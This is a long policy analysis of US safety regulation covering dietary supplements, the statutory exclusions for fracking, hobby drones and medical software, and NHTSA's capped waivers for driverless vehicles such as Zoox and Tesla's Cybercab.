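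In a separate study of acute liver failure, supplements' share of the cases caused by drugs or supplements also rose, from 12.4 percent in 1998–2007 to 21.1 percent in 2007–2015, according to Likhitsup, Chen and Fontana (2024) in *Estimated Exposure to 6 Potentially Hepatotoxic Botanicals in US Adults*. Their own study used a national survey of 9,685 adults between 2017 and March 2020, in which 4.7 percent had taken at least one of six plant products that doctors have linked to liver injury, most often turmeric. Fewer than half of the adults approached took part, and the researchers could not check doses or ingredients. The survey did not measure how many users were injured.

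Some supplements also contain drugs that are not listed on the label. Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, counted 776 adulterated products in FDA warnings from 2007 through 2016. Companies marketed 353 for sexual enhancement, 317 for weight loss and 92 for muscle building. Many contained sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra, or sibutramine, a weight-loss drug withdrawn in 2010 over heart risks. Sildenafil can lower blood pressure dangerously in men who take nitrates. Some of these men may choose a "natural" product because their doctor has ruled out Viagra.

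The 776 products are only those in which the FDA caught hidden drugs, so the count does not measure how common the practice is. Two large recalls in 2009 added 99 of them. The 1994 act does not permit hidden drugs, which make a product an unapproved drug whatever its label says, and a premarket approval rule would not stop a company willing to lie. But the FDA may find such companies harder to spot because the law does not require anyone to tell it which supplements are on sale. The agency found drugs more than once in 28 products, and in 19 of those, the second or third finding included a drug it had not found in the product before.

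### Repairs since 1994

A 2006 law requires companies to report serious adverse events to the FDA. If it had existed earlier, Metabolife would have had to report serious events like the 92 that GAO found, though not the thousands of milder complaints. In 2007 the FDA issued manufacturing rules, authorized by the 1994 act, that require companies to control the identity, purity, strength and composition of their products. These rules help keep lead out of pills, but they do not address whether an accurately labeled ingredient is safe.

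The FDA inspects few supplement facilities. In 2015 it reported that it had inspected about 500 of nearly 13,000 registered facilities and found violations at almost 300. At that pace, it would inspect each facility once every 26 years on average. The high failure rate may overstate the industry's problems if inspectors went first to companies they already suspected.

In 2011 Congress also gave the FDA power to order recalls of food, including supplements. The agency acted much faster in 2013 than it had on ephedra. In September it learned of an outbreak of hepatitis in Hawaii among people who had taken OxyElite Pro, a weight-loss supplement. In October it warned the manufacturer, USPlabs, that the product contained a new ingredient without the required evidence of safety. In November it threatened to halt sales, and the company recalled the product within days but maintained that the ingredient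 was legal and safe. The FDA eventually identified 27 patients in Hawaii who had taken the supplement. One died and another needed a liver transplant.

The FDA needed only about two months to act against OxyElite Pro because it could point to missing evidence about a new ingredient, while for ephedra it had to prove a risk. The notice requirement did not keep OxyElite Pro off the market, though, because it works only if the company files a notice. The FDA also does not always act quickly on new ingredients. The Defense Department removed products with the stimulant DMAA from military bases in 2011, but the FDA took another 16 months to warn consumers and was still sending warning letters to manufacturers years later.

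Critics also want it to be easier for the FDA to remove older ingredients. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, proposed letting the agency remove any supplement that "cannot reasonably be expected to be safe," a test much like the current one for new ingredients. CSPI (2022) also asked for the FDA to have clear authority to recall supplements that contain prescription drugs. Pew notes that the FDA's power to order recalls does not cover most drugs, so it may not cover a supplement that contains a hidden one.

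Companies can also avoid the 75-day notice by first using a new ingredient in food, because ingredients already in the food supply need no notice if they have not been chemically altered. A company can add the ingredient to food without telling the FDA if it decides for itself that experts generally recognize the ingredient as safe. According to *Mid-year 2026* (2026), from the trade news site NutraIngredients, the FDA has tentatively scheduled a proposed rule for December 2026 that would require companies to report these decisions.

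### Growth and innovation

Daniel Fabricant, who heads the Natural Products Association, a trade group, says the federal framework has supported innovation for decades. The market has grown. The figures below are estimates, because nobody keeps a complete list of products, and they may count products differently.

| Period | Products on sale | Annual sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | About 4,000 | About $4 billion |
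| 2000–2002 | More than 29,000 | $18.7 billion |
| Late 2010s | About 80,000 | About $40 billion |
| Mid-2020s | About 100,000 | More than $50 billion |

Consumer prices roughly doubled over these three decades, so sales grew about sixfold after inflation. The act cannot explain all of this growth, because the use of vitamins and minerals had been rising since the 1970s. But the number of products rose much faster than the share of adults who take them, which suggests that easy market entry contributed.

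Many of the new products may have been new mixtures or brands of old ingredients. The act encourages this, because a company that recombines old ingredients does not have to file even the 75-day notice. Evidence that the products work has not kept pace with their number. *A Framework for Developing Intake and Use Guidance for Dietary Supplement Bioactives* (Novotny, Dwyer et al., 2026) describes a large body of evidence for vitamins and minerals but limited and incomplete evidence for other ingredients, such as plant extracts, and attributes this partly to a lack of funding and incentives for research.

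Companies have several reasons not to run trials. They can sell without one, and a trial of a common herb also benefits every competitor that sells it. If a trial shows that a product treats a disease, advertising that result legally makes the product a drug. Customers may not reward the effort either. In surveys cited by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, many regular users said they would keep taking some supplements even if clinical studies showed them to be ineffective.

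The industry has its own complaint about incentives, which is that the law can bar companies from selling an ingredient as a supplement if someone studied it as a drug first. Daniells (2026), in *New bill seeks to fix drug preclusion provision*, reports that Representative Diana Harshbarger introduced a bill in September 2026 to narrow this rule. Trade groups welcomed it, while some experts said it left other obstacles to innovation in the 1994 act untouched.

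The better argument for the act is that it keeps supplements available and affordable. Iron and folic acid are useful to pregnant women and cheap to make, but a manufacturer that had to run drug trials would need to recover the cost from buyers. Avigan and colleagues count more than 400 applications from 2004 to 2013 to develop plant-based products as drugs. The FDA had approved two of them by 2016, though some of the rest were still in trials. Requiring drug-style approval for every supplement would therefore probably have removed most herbal products from the market, whether or not they were harmful. More than 13,000 people wrote to the FDA opposing a ban on ephedra, and many saw it as a matter of personal choice.

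That argument assumes that buyers know what they are choosing. Surveys cited in the 2005 report suggest that many Americans believe the government regulates supplements much as it does nonprescription drugs, and nearly two-thirds of respondents in one poll thought herbal products were safe or completely safe. Requiring companies to show safety but not effectiveness would cost less than drug approval and still catch some dangerous products.

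### Product lists, age limits and the 2026 preemption bill

Congress is considering a smaller step, the Dietary Supplement Listing Act, which Durbin reintroduced in January 2026 after it failed in 2022 and 2024. Representative Maxine Dexter introduced a House version in April. Companies would send the FDA each product's label, ingredients and health claims for a list the public could search, but the FDA would still not approve the products.

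The Council for Responsible Nutrition, another trade group, supports the bill. The Natural Products Association opposes it, arguing that it would burden honest companies and do little about dishonest ones, and Fabricant says it would divert money from product development. Companies that hide drugs in their pills would be unlikely to list them truthfully, but if the bill passed, the FDA could look for products missing from the list, which it cannot do now.

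Some states have acted on their own to limit sales to minors. New York has banned the sale of weight-loss and muscle-building supplements to minors since April 2024. In September 2026 California enacted a law that bars sales of such pills to teenagers without a doctor's prescription, according to CSPI's *Gov. Newsom blocks teen access to harmful supplements* (2026). A New Jersey bill from the same month, which covers creatine and green tea extract, would require age checks and fine sellers who break the rules. Supporters of such laws worry that the products encourage eating disorders, but the evidence for a link is mixed, according to Daniells's *New Jersey legislator introduces restrictive supplements bill* (2026). Teenagers who already have an eating disorder may seek out diet pills, which makes cause hard to separate from effect. Comparing states before and after they adopt age limits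 could help separate the two.

A bill before the House could end those comparisons by barring any state requirement on supplements that is not identical to federal law. Representative Nick Langworthy of New York introduced H.R. 7366, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Dietary Supplement Regulatory Uniformity Act* (2026), in February. The Council for Responsible Nutrition's *CRN Applauds Introduction of Dietary Supplement Regulatory Uniformity Act* (2026) argues that differing state rules raise costs and confuse consumers, citing proposals on melatonin labels in Texas and expiration dates in California. The concern is reasonable for labels, since a company that sells nationwide would rather print a single version.

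The case is weaker for safety. At an April hearing, Langworthy objected to state restrictions "often beyond what the FDA has already reviewed and determined to be safe" (NutraIngredients, *Rep. Langworthy continues push for Dietary Supplement Regulatory Uniformity Act*, 2026). The FDA makes no such determination for most supplements before they go on sale. The bill would therefore stop states from exceeding federal rules that include few safety requirements for particular ingredients.

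Unlike the ceiling for car safety, the bill could block state rules on subjects that no federal rule covers, because it bars any requirement "in addition to" federal ones. The law firm Venable warns in *The Dietary Supplement Regulatory Uniformity Act* that courts could apply this to age limits, state ingredient bans and Proposition 65, a California law that requires warnings about certain toxic chemicals. The bill also has no clause preserving injury suits, so manufacturers could argue that its ban on state "requirements" blocks some of them.

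States could ask the FDA for an exemption for a rule that is stricter than federal law, or for one that addresses a compelling local condition and does not conflict with federal law. The FDA could refuse, and it could grant an exemption only by issuing a regulation after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A state worried about a new ingredient would therefore have to wait for the FDA, which took almost seven years to go from its first ephedra proposal to a ban.

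The listing and preemption bills were still in committee in July 2026, and both will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress convenes in January. Durbin will have retired by then, but Democrats will control both chambers. Stern (2026), in *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms*, says mandatory listing could be a point of contention in the new Congress.

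## Exclusion by definition: fracking, hobby drones and medical software

A safety statute applies only to what it defines, such as a "drug," an "aircraft" or a "device." Congress can therefore exempt an activity without changing the statute's other rules, by rewriting the definition to exclude it. The agency then usually cannot act against the activity under that statute at all, however strong the evidence, whereas the FDA can still go to court with evidence against a dangerous supplement. Congress excluded fracking this way in 2005 and some medical software in 2016. In 2012 it did something similar for hobby drones, barring rules on a class of aircraft that it defined.

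### Fracking and "underground injection"

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, pumps fluid and sand down a well at high enough pressure to crack the rock. The sand holds the cracks open so that oil or gas can flow out. The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 regulates "underground injection" to keep it from contaminating drinking water. For more than two decades the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not count fracking as injection, reasoning that the main purpose of such a well is to get gas out. A federal appeals court rejected that reading in an opinion by Judge Birch (1997). According to the Congressional Research Service (2013), the court ruled that fracking for coalbed methane, the gas in coal seams, was underground injection in Alabama and had to be regulated.

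The EPA then studied fracking in coal seams and reported in 2004 that the risk to drinking water was small, except where companies used diesel fuel. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 excluded fracking fluids other than diesel from the definition. Although the EPA had studied only coal seams, the exclusion covers all oil, gas and geothermal wells, including the deep shale wells that soon dominated the industry.

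The exclusion changed little at first, since the EPA had never regulated fracking on its own initiative. Its main effect was to stop the agency from doing so as fracking spread. States kept all their powers, and most producing states have their own rules on well construction. New York, Vermont and Maryland have banned fracking. The EPA kept its authority over fracking that uses diesel, and a general emergency power over contamination that threatens public health.

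The EPA was slow to use its authority over diesel. A 2011 investigation by House Democrats found that companies had injected about 32 million gallons of diesel, or fluids containing it, between 2005 and 2009, and that none had sought a permit. The EPA did not issue final guidance on diesel permits until February 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing and Safe Drinking Water Act Regulatory Issues*.

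Fracked wells produced less than 7 percent of US natural gas in 2000 and about two-thirds in 2015, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. Horizontal drilling and high gas prices were major causes of this growth. Supporters of the exclusion can argue that requiring a federal permit for every well would have slowed it, but nobody knows by how much, because the EPA never wrote such a rule for ordinary fracking.

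The EPA's national assessment, *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2016), concluded that fracking activities can affect drinking water under some circumstances. It listed six:

- withdrawing water where or when it is scarce
- spills of fracking fluids or wastewater
- injection into wells that leak
- injection directly into underground drinking water sources
- discharge of poorly treated wastewater into rivers and streams
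- disposal of wastewater in unlined pits

The EPA said it had too little data to estimate how often these problems occur nationally. A 2015 draft had found no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts," but the agency dropped that phrase after its scientific advisers questioned the support for it. The 2005 exclusion most directly affects the third and fourth circumstances, which an injection permit would address. Repealing it would do little about spills, scarce water or wastewater in rivers.

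In *Hydraulic Fracturing and Infant Health*, Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Katherine Meckel (2017) looked for health effects in records of more than 1.1 million births in Pennsylvania from 2004 to 2013. They compared babies whose mothers lived close to a well site with those whose mothers lived farther away, before and after fracking began there. They also compared siblings, only some of whom had been exposed before birth, to remove differences between families that stay constant over time.

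Babies whose mothers lived within 1 kilometer of an active site were 25 percent more likely to weigh under 2,500 grams (about 5.5 pounds) at birth. About 8 percent of American babies weigh that little, so an increase of this size would mean about two extra cases per hundred births. Effects were smaller between 1 and 3 kilometers, and there was little evidence of any farther away.

The study is good evidence that living very near a fracking site harms some infants, but it does not measure the effect of the exclusion. A fracking site brings truck traffic, diesel exhaust, noise and changes in local income, as well as any risk to groundwater, and the study could not separate their effects. The Safe Drinking Water Act would not have limited exhaust or noise. Every site was also subject to the same federal law, so there was no comparison group of similar wells under federal permits.

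### Hobby drones and "model aircraft"

For decades the FAA left model aircraft to voluntary standards. In 2007, as small drones became popular, it asserted authority over commercial ones but kept the voluntary approach for hobbyists, according to the law firm Benesch. In 2012 Congress wrote that approach into law by barring the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that met certain conditions.

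*Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Garland, 2018) sets out the conditions. The aircraft had to weigh no more than 55 pounds, stay within sight of its operator, be flown strictly for recreation and give way to crewed aircraft. The operator had to follow the safety guidelines of a nationwide hobby organization and notify the airport before flying within five miles of it. The FAA could still act against anyone who endangered other aircraft.

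These conditions suited a hobby in which people often built their own planes, needed practice to keep them in the air and mostly flew at club fields. Within a few years, cheap sensors of the kind used in smartphones let manufacturers sell ready-to-fly drones that held their position by satellite navigation and sent live video to the operator. A beginner who had never heard of a club could fly one from a backyard near an airport, and the camera made it tempting to fly out of sight. The FAA said pilots reported 238 drone sightings in 2014 and more than 650 by early August 2015. Some of the objects may have been birds or balloons, but the increase alarmed the agency.

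In December 2015 the FAA began requiring owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register, pay $5 and mark the aircraft with a number. Owners who failed to register could face up to three years in prison, according to Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation. About 760,000 hobbyists registered, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*.

John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the registration requirement for model aircraft. The FAA had argued that registration served the 2012 act's goal of improving aviation safety. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the court had to follow the statute as written and said of repealing it, "Perhaps Congress should do so. Perhaps not," Lawfare reports. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomed the decision as a victory for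 the rule of law and noted that the FAA could still act against dangerous fliers. But that power applies mostly after the fact, and it helps little if nobody can identify the flier.

Congress restored registration in a defense bill that December. In 2018 Taylor lost a second case, in which he challenged the FAA's 2016 rule for small drones by arguing that recreational models were not "aircraft". The court held that a drone was exempt from the rule if it met every condition for exemption and subject to it otherwise. The same drone could therefore be exempt or regulated depending on how its owner was flying it, and an officer on the ground could not tell which by looking at the drone.

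In October 2018 Congress repealed the 2012 provision and replaced it with a conditional exemption. Recreational fliers still do not need the certificate that commercial pilots must earn, but they must register, pass a basic safety test, get permission to fly in controlled airspace, such as the airspace around airports, and stay below 400 feet elsewhere. The FAA can also write general rules that apply to them, and it later issued one requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and location.

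The first confirmed collision between a drone and a crewed aircraft in the United States happened in September 2017, when a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island. The helicopter landed safely. The registration requirement for hobbyists was suspended at the time, and investigators traced the owner through a serial number on a recovered motor and the manufacturer's sales records. The 2012 exemption did not cover the flight because the hobbyist had flown the drone out of sight. The exemption may still have contributed indirectly, since many buyers of the new drones had never had to learn any rules.

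### Medical software and "device"

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only meet general requirements such as accurate labeling, and most go on sale without review. Most class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, need FDA clearance, which usually means showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a less strictly regulated class, and researchers have studied the effects.

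The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from all three classes by excluding it from the legal definition of a device. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j* lists five kinds: administrative software, wellness software, electronic patient records, software that stores or displays test results, and some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The last kind must meet four criteria, which the table applies to a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model rates each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

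| Criterion | Epic's sepsis model | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment | Uses data from the patient's record, such as laboratory results | Probably, unless it relies on continuous monitoring |
| Displays or analyzes medical information | Analyzes the patient's record | Yes |
| Supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional | Alerts staff to the risk of one urgent condition | No, as the FDA reads the criterion |
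| Lets the professional review the basis for the recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Uses a proprietary formula that combines many decision trees, for a decision staff must make quickly | Doubtful |

Software must pass all four criteria to be excluded, so the model is probably a device on the FDA's reading. Epic nevertheless released the first version in 2018 without FDA authorization, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) describes a different sepsis tool, which the FDA authorized in 2024. Hospitals can therefore choose between a tool that has passed through federal review and one that has not. Epic could argue that the statute does not mention urgency, and no court has settled the question.

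### The FDA's changing reading of the criteria

After drafts in 2017 and 2019, the FDA published a final interpretation in 2022 that kept many products under its control. The agency treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or a risk score for a specific disease. Senator Bill Cassidy, among other critics, argued that the agency had added limits that Congress never wrote. According to Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, developers also complained that they had to invent alternatives even when medical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment.

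The FDA issued a looser version of its guidance on January 6, 2026, without first seeking public comment. The agency says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) shows how fine the new distinctions can be. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be sold without review, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours needs review. The guidance sets no cutoff between the two.

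The FDA still considers such software a device under the law but is choosing not to enforce the rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The agency can reverse this policy quickly if patients get hurt, but developers get less certainty than they would if the FDA read the statute as excluding their software. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has at times been too strict with low-risk software, but they also ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety to some extent.

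The FDA changed its treatment of wellness products even more abruptly. In 2025 it warned the company WHOOP that its wearable blood pressure monitor was a medical device because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. In January 2026, with no change to the Cures Act, the FDA announced that non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure can count as wellness products if their makers avoid medical claims and meet other conditions. The same week it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Deregulation on the Menu* (2026).

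Neither of the January documents discusses generative AI in detail, although chatbots fit the four criteria poorly. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that a clinician cannot review the basis for a language model's advice, because any explanation the model gives is just more output and may cite sources that do not support it. A defender could reply that a doctor can check the advice by opening the cited guideline, without knowing how the model produced it, but this works only if the doctor has time to look.

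Instructions may not keep a chatbot within the criteria either. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) found that two popular models, even when told to follow the FDA's guidance, readily gave the kind of advice that would make them medical devices. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about regulating generative AI in medical devices. The agency proposes to judge risk by how much the software does on its own and how serious a wrong answer would be. The paper does not specify which uses of generative AI count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

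The definition also influences what companies build. The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. A lawyer it interviewed said that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space," for example by sticking to administrative work. Starting outside the regulated space may be sensible for a new technology, but companies that stay there have little reason to run the trials that riskier and perhaps more useful products would need.

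### How well tools without FDA review perform

The best evidence comes from hospitals that tested Epic's tools on their own patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined 22 such studies covering 2.3 million patients. They compared the tools on a standard measure of accuracy, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. On this measure, guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

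| Epic tool | Epic's own figure | Pooled result from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Epic replied that the studies mostly tested its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's current sepsis model on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old version at every site.

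Even so, the model raised many false alarms. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis. Hospitals can choose a different threshold, but catching more cases would mean more false alarms. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organizations still used the original model.

These studies measure accuracy, so they cannot show whether the tools harmed or helped patients. FDA review might not have produced much better evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI devices the FDA had authorized by August 2024, which found that 24 percent had no clinical performance study and only 2 percent of the studies were randomized trials. The sepsis model's legal status also makes it hard to know what to blame for its weak early record. If the model is legally a device,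 the FDA's failure to enforce the law is more to blame than Congress's decision to exclude some software. Either way, no regulator checked Epic's figures before hospitals relied on them. The earliest outside study of the model in the review by Patel and colleagues appeared in 2021, three years after the model's release.

### How the three exclusions compare

| | Fracking, 2005 | Hobby drones, 2012 | Medical software, 2016 |
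|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All fracking fluids except diesel | Small recreational aircraft that met a list of conditions | Five kinds of software, with four criteria for decision support |
| Authority the agency kept | Diesel and emergencies | Action against fliers who endangered other aircraft | Power to bring some excluded software back under its rules |
| How it can end | Act of Congress | Act of Congress, passed in 2018 | FDA order for some software, act of Congress for the rest |

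Bills to repeal the fracking exclusion have failed since at least 2008, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 7231* (2008) proposed to add fracking to the definition of underground injection. The drone provision lasted less than seven years. The fracking exclusion has probably lasted longer partly because it benefits a large industry that would otherwise have to pay for permits, whereas the drone provision benefited hobbyists. Commercial drone companies wanted the drone provision repealed because a hobbyist's crash could turn the public against their own flights. Hundreds of thousands of hobbyists had also already registered, so the burden of the new rules was small and familiar.

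The Cures Act is the only one of the three that lets the agency undo part of the exclusion itself. The FDA can bring a decision-support, patient-record or test-result function back under device regulation if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. This safeguard is useful, but it does not cover administrative or wellness software. The FDA may also lack the information to use it, because the device rules that require manufacturers to report injuries and malfunctions do not apply to excluded software. The evidence would probably have to come from hospitals, researchers or lawsuits.

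## Capped waivers: autonomous vehicles

Federal car safety standards were written for cars with human drivers. A company that wants to run a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors needs a waiver from NHTSA, and the law caps most waivers at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. Unlike the exclusions by definition for fracking and medical software, a waiver covers a single company's vehicle, expires, and can carry conditions. Companies that want to build driverless taxis in large numbers have spent almost a decade asking Congress to raise the cap.

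### What the federal standards test

NHTSA's standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, and how well a vehicle protects people in a crash. NHTSA investigates when a vehicle certified by its maker appears not to comply. A driverless vehicle's design can itself violate a standard. For example, the brake standard requires a brake pedal, but Zoox's robotaxi has none because no human ever drives it, according to NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026).

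Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, adds sensors and computers to a car model that the carmaker has already certified, and leaves the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors in place. Its current fleet therefore does not need the federal approval that Zoox needed, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

None of the standards tests how well a vehicle drives, which did not matter when every car had a driver, because states test drivers before licensing them. NHTSA can treat dangerous driving software as a safety defect and seek a recall, but usually only after the software is on the road. As a result, a converted car gets no federal check of its driving before it carries passengers. A car without a steering wheel does get a federal review, but only because it lacks required equipment.

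### How a waiver works

The waiver's statutory name is "temporary exemption," and NHTSA administers it under its Part 555 regulation. An applicant must qualify on at least one of four statutory grounds, which NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) quotes.

| Ground | What the applicant must show | Who or how many | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship despite a good-faith effort | Makers of no more than 10,000 vehicles a year | 3 years |
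| New safety feature | The waiver would help develop or test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The waiver would help develop or test the vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
| Equal overall safety | The standard keeps the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as ordinary ones | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |

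NHTSA must also find that the waiver serves the public interest and the goals of the car safety law. It has to publish the application, take comments and give reasons for its decision. The FAA, by contrast, began its SpaceShipTwo waiver without an application.

The term limits how long a company may build the vehicles. The vehicles stay legal for as long as they last, subject to the waiver's conditions, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. A company that builds the maximum for two years therefore ends up with 5,000. If it applies for renewal at least 60 days before the term ends, the waiver continues until NHTSA decides. NHTSA can end or change a waiver that no longer serves the public interest or that a company obtained with false information, and anyone may petition it to do so.

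A separate provision allows exemptions for research, demonstrations, training and a few similar uses, with no cap on the number of vehicles. NHTSA decides these requests by letter. Until 2025 it granted them only for imported vehicles, because its regulations covered only imports. This favored companies that built their prototypes abroad. From 2016 through 2025 NHTSA approved more than 460 imported driverless vehicles for over 360 projects in 31 states. Since 2015, Congress has also let established carmakers test noncompliant vehicles on public roads without requesting an exemption.

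### Five applications in eight years

| Applicant | Vehicle | Filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors (GM) | Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel | January 2018 | GM withdrew it in 2020 |
| Nuro | R2 delivery vehicle | October 2018 | NHTSA granted it in February 2020 |
| Ford | Robotaxi without manual controls | July 2021 | Ford withdrew it in 2023 |
| GM | Origin shuttle, for its Cruise robotaxi unit | February 2022 | GM withdrew it in 2024 |
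| Zoox | Robotaxi with facing seats | August 2025 | NHTSA granted it in July 2026 |

Nuro, a California startup, had the easiest case. Its R2 was a small electric vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour and no room for people, so it had no occupants who needed the required windshield or mirrors. NHTSA granted the waiver on the low-emission ground, which requires a weaker safety showing than the equal-safety ground. The decision still took about 16 months. Nuro built few R2s and later turned to licensing its driving software, so the first waiver shows little about what happens when a company approaches the cap.

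GM's second application went more than two years without a decision. In a June 2025 letter, NHTSA (2025) acknowledged that its process suited traditional vehicles and had led to long waits for driverless ones. Slow reviews probably discouraged some companies, and GM cited regulatory uncertainty, along with cost, when it shelved the Origin. But Ford had already given up on its self-driving partner, Argo AI, before it withdrew its application, and GM's decision followed a serious accident that had taken Cruise's driverless cars off the road. The withdrawals therefore can't be attributed to the waiver system alone.

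In its 2025 letter, NHTSA promised decisions within months rather than years. It published fuller instructions for applicants, and instead of trying to settle every condition at the start, it now grants a waiver with initial operating terms and revises them by letter as the technology changes. Zoox, the first company to go through the new process, waited about eleven months.

### What NHTSA asked of Zoox

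Zoox first tried to avoid needing a waiver by certifying in 2022 that its robotaxi met the existing standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry, and the two sides were at a standoff for about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox maintained in a letter to the agency that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. But in August 2025 it received the first demonstration waiver for US-built vehicles, which let it give free rides, and applied for a commercial one.

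The commercial waiver runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, rear visibility, brakes and crash protection. NHTSA (2026) granted it on the ground of equal overall safety. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years but may not sell any to the public. According to Carrier Management (2026), it must also:

- report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road
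- keep all its remote operators in the United States
- publish maps of where its vehicles run

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the equipment on the Zoox performs better than the waived standards require, but the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately." The waiver lets NHTSA add or tighten operating conditions for Zoox without writing a general rule, a power it lacks over Waymo, which drives far more miles.

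On the day the waiver took effect, NHTSA issued a rule that lets its administrator apply waivers to vehicles built before the waiver date. Previously, a waiver generally covered only vehicles built after it took effect. The change matters in practice because Zoox had a fleet of 105 vehicles at the time. It was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. NHTSA later extended the comment period by 30 days at the request of a carmakers' trade group.

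### Tesla's attempt to avoid the cap

Tesla has taken the approach that Zoox abandoned, certifying that its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets every applicable standard. It therefore claims that it needs no waiver and is not subject to the 2,500-vehicle limit. NHTSA opened an audit on September 3, 2026, the day the Cybercab began commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and focuses on the extent to which Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to a car with no driver.

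Tesla could find some support in NHTSA's December 2020 notice on vehicles that the government's tests do not fit. But a missing brake pedal is different from a test that cannot be run, and NHTSA insists that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes rewriting them. The public cannot judge Tesla's reasoning. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent the company 21 questions and that the public version of the answers contains no information.

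If Tesla's reading is upheld, the cap will matter little, because any competitor could certify its vehicles the same way. If it is rejected, Tesla could apply for a waiver, and the new rule on earlier vehicles might let NHTSA extend that waiver to the Cybercabs Tesla has already built.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA is working on two kinds of rules. The first would remove requirements that make no sense without a driver. In 2026 it proposed to excuse vehicles without manual controls from the rules on windshield wiping, defrosting and gear displays, and to change how the brake standard applies to them. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* predicts that individual waivers may no longer be necessary once this work is done. The cap and the conditions that NHTSA can attach to a waiver would then no longer apply to these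 vehicles, without any vote in Congress.

The second kind would test driving itself. NHTSA began the process in March 2026 and is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an arm of the engineering society SAE to gather data for it. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. If the first set of rules is finished much earlier, companies will for a time be able to build unlimited numbers of driverless cars with no federal standard that tests how they drive.

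A driving standard is hard to write because federal law requires it to be objective, with tests that manufacturers can run themselves. In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations regulation that instead requires manufacturers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and to monitor their vehicles after release. NHTSA cannot simply copy this approach because two competent reviewers could disagree about the same safety case.

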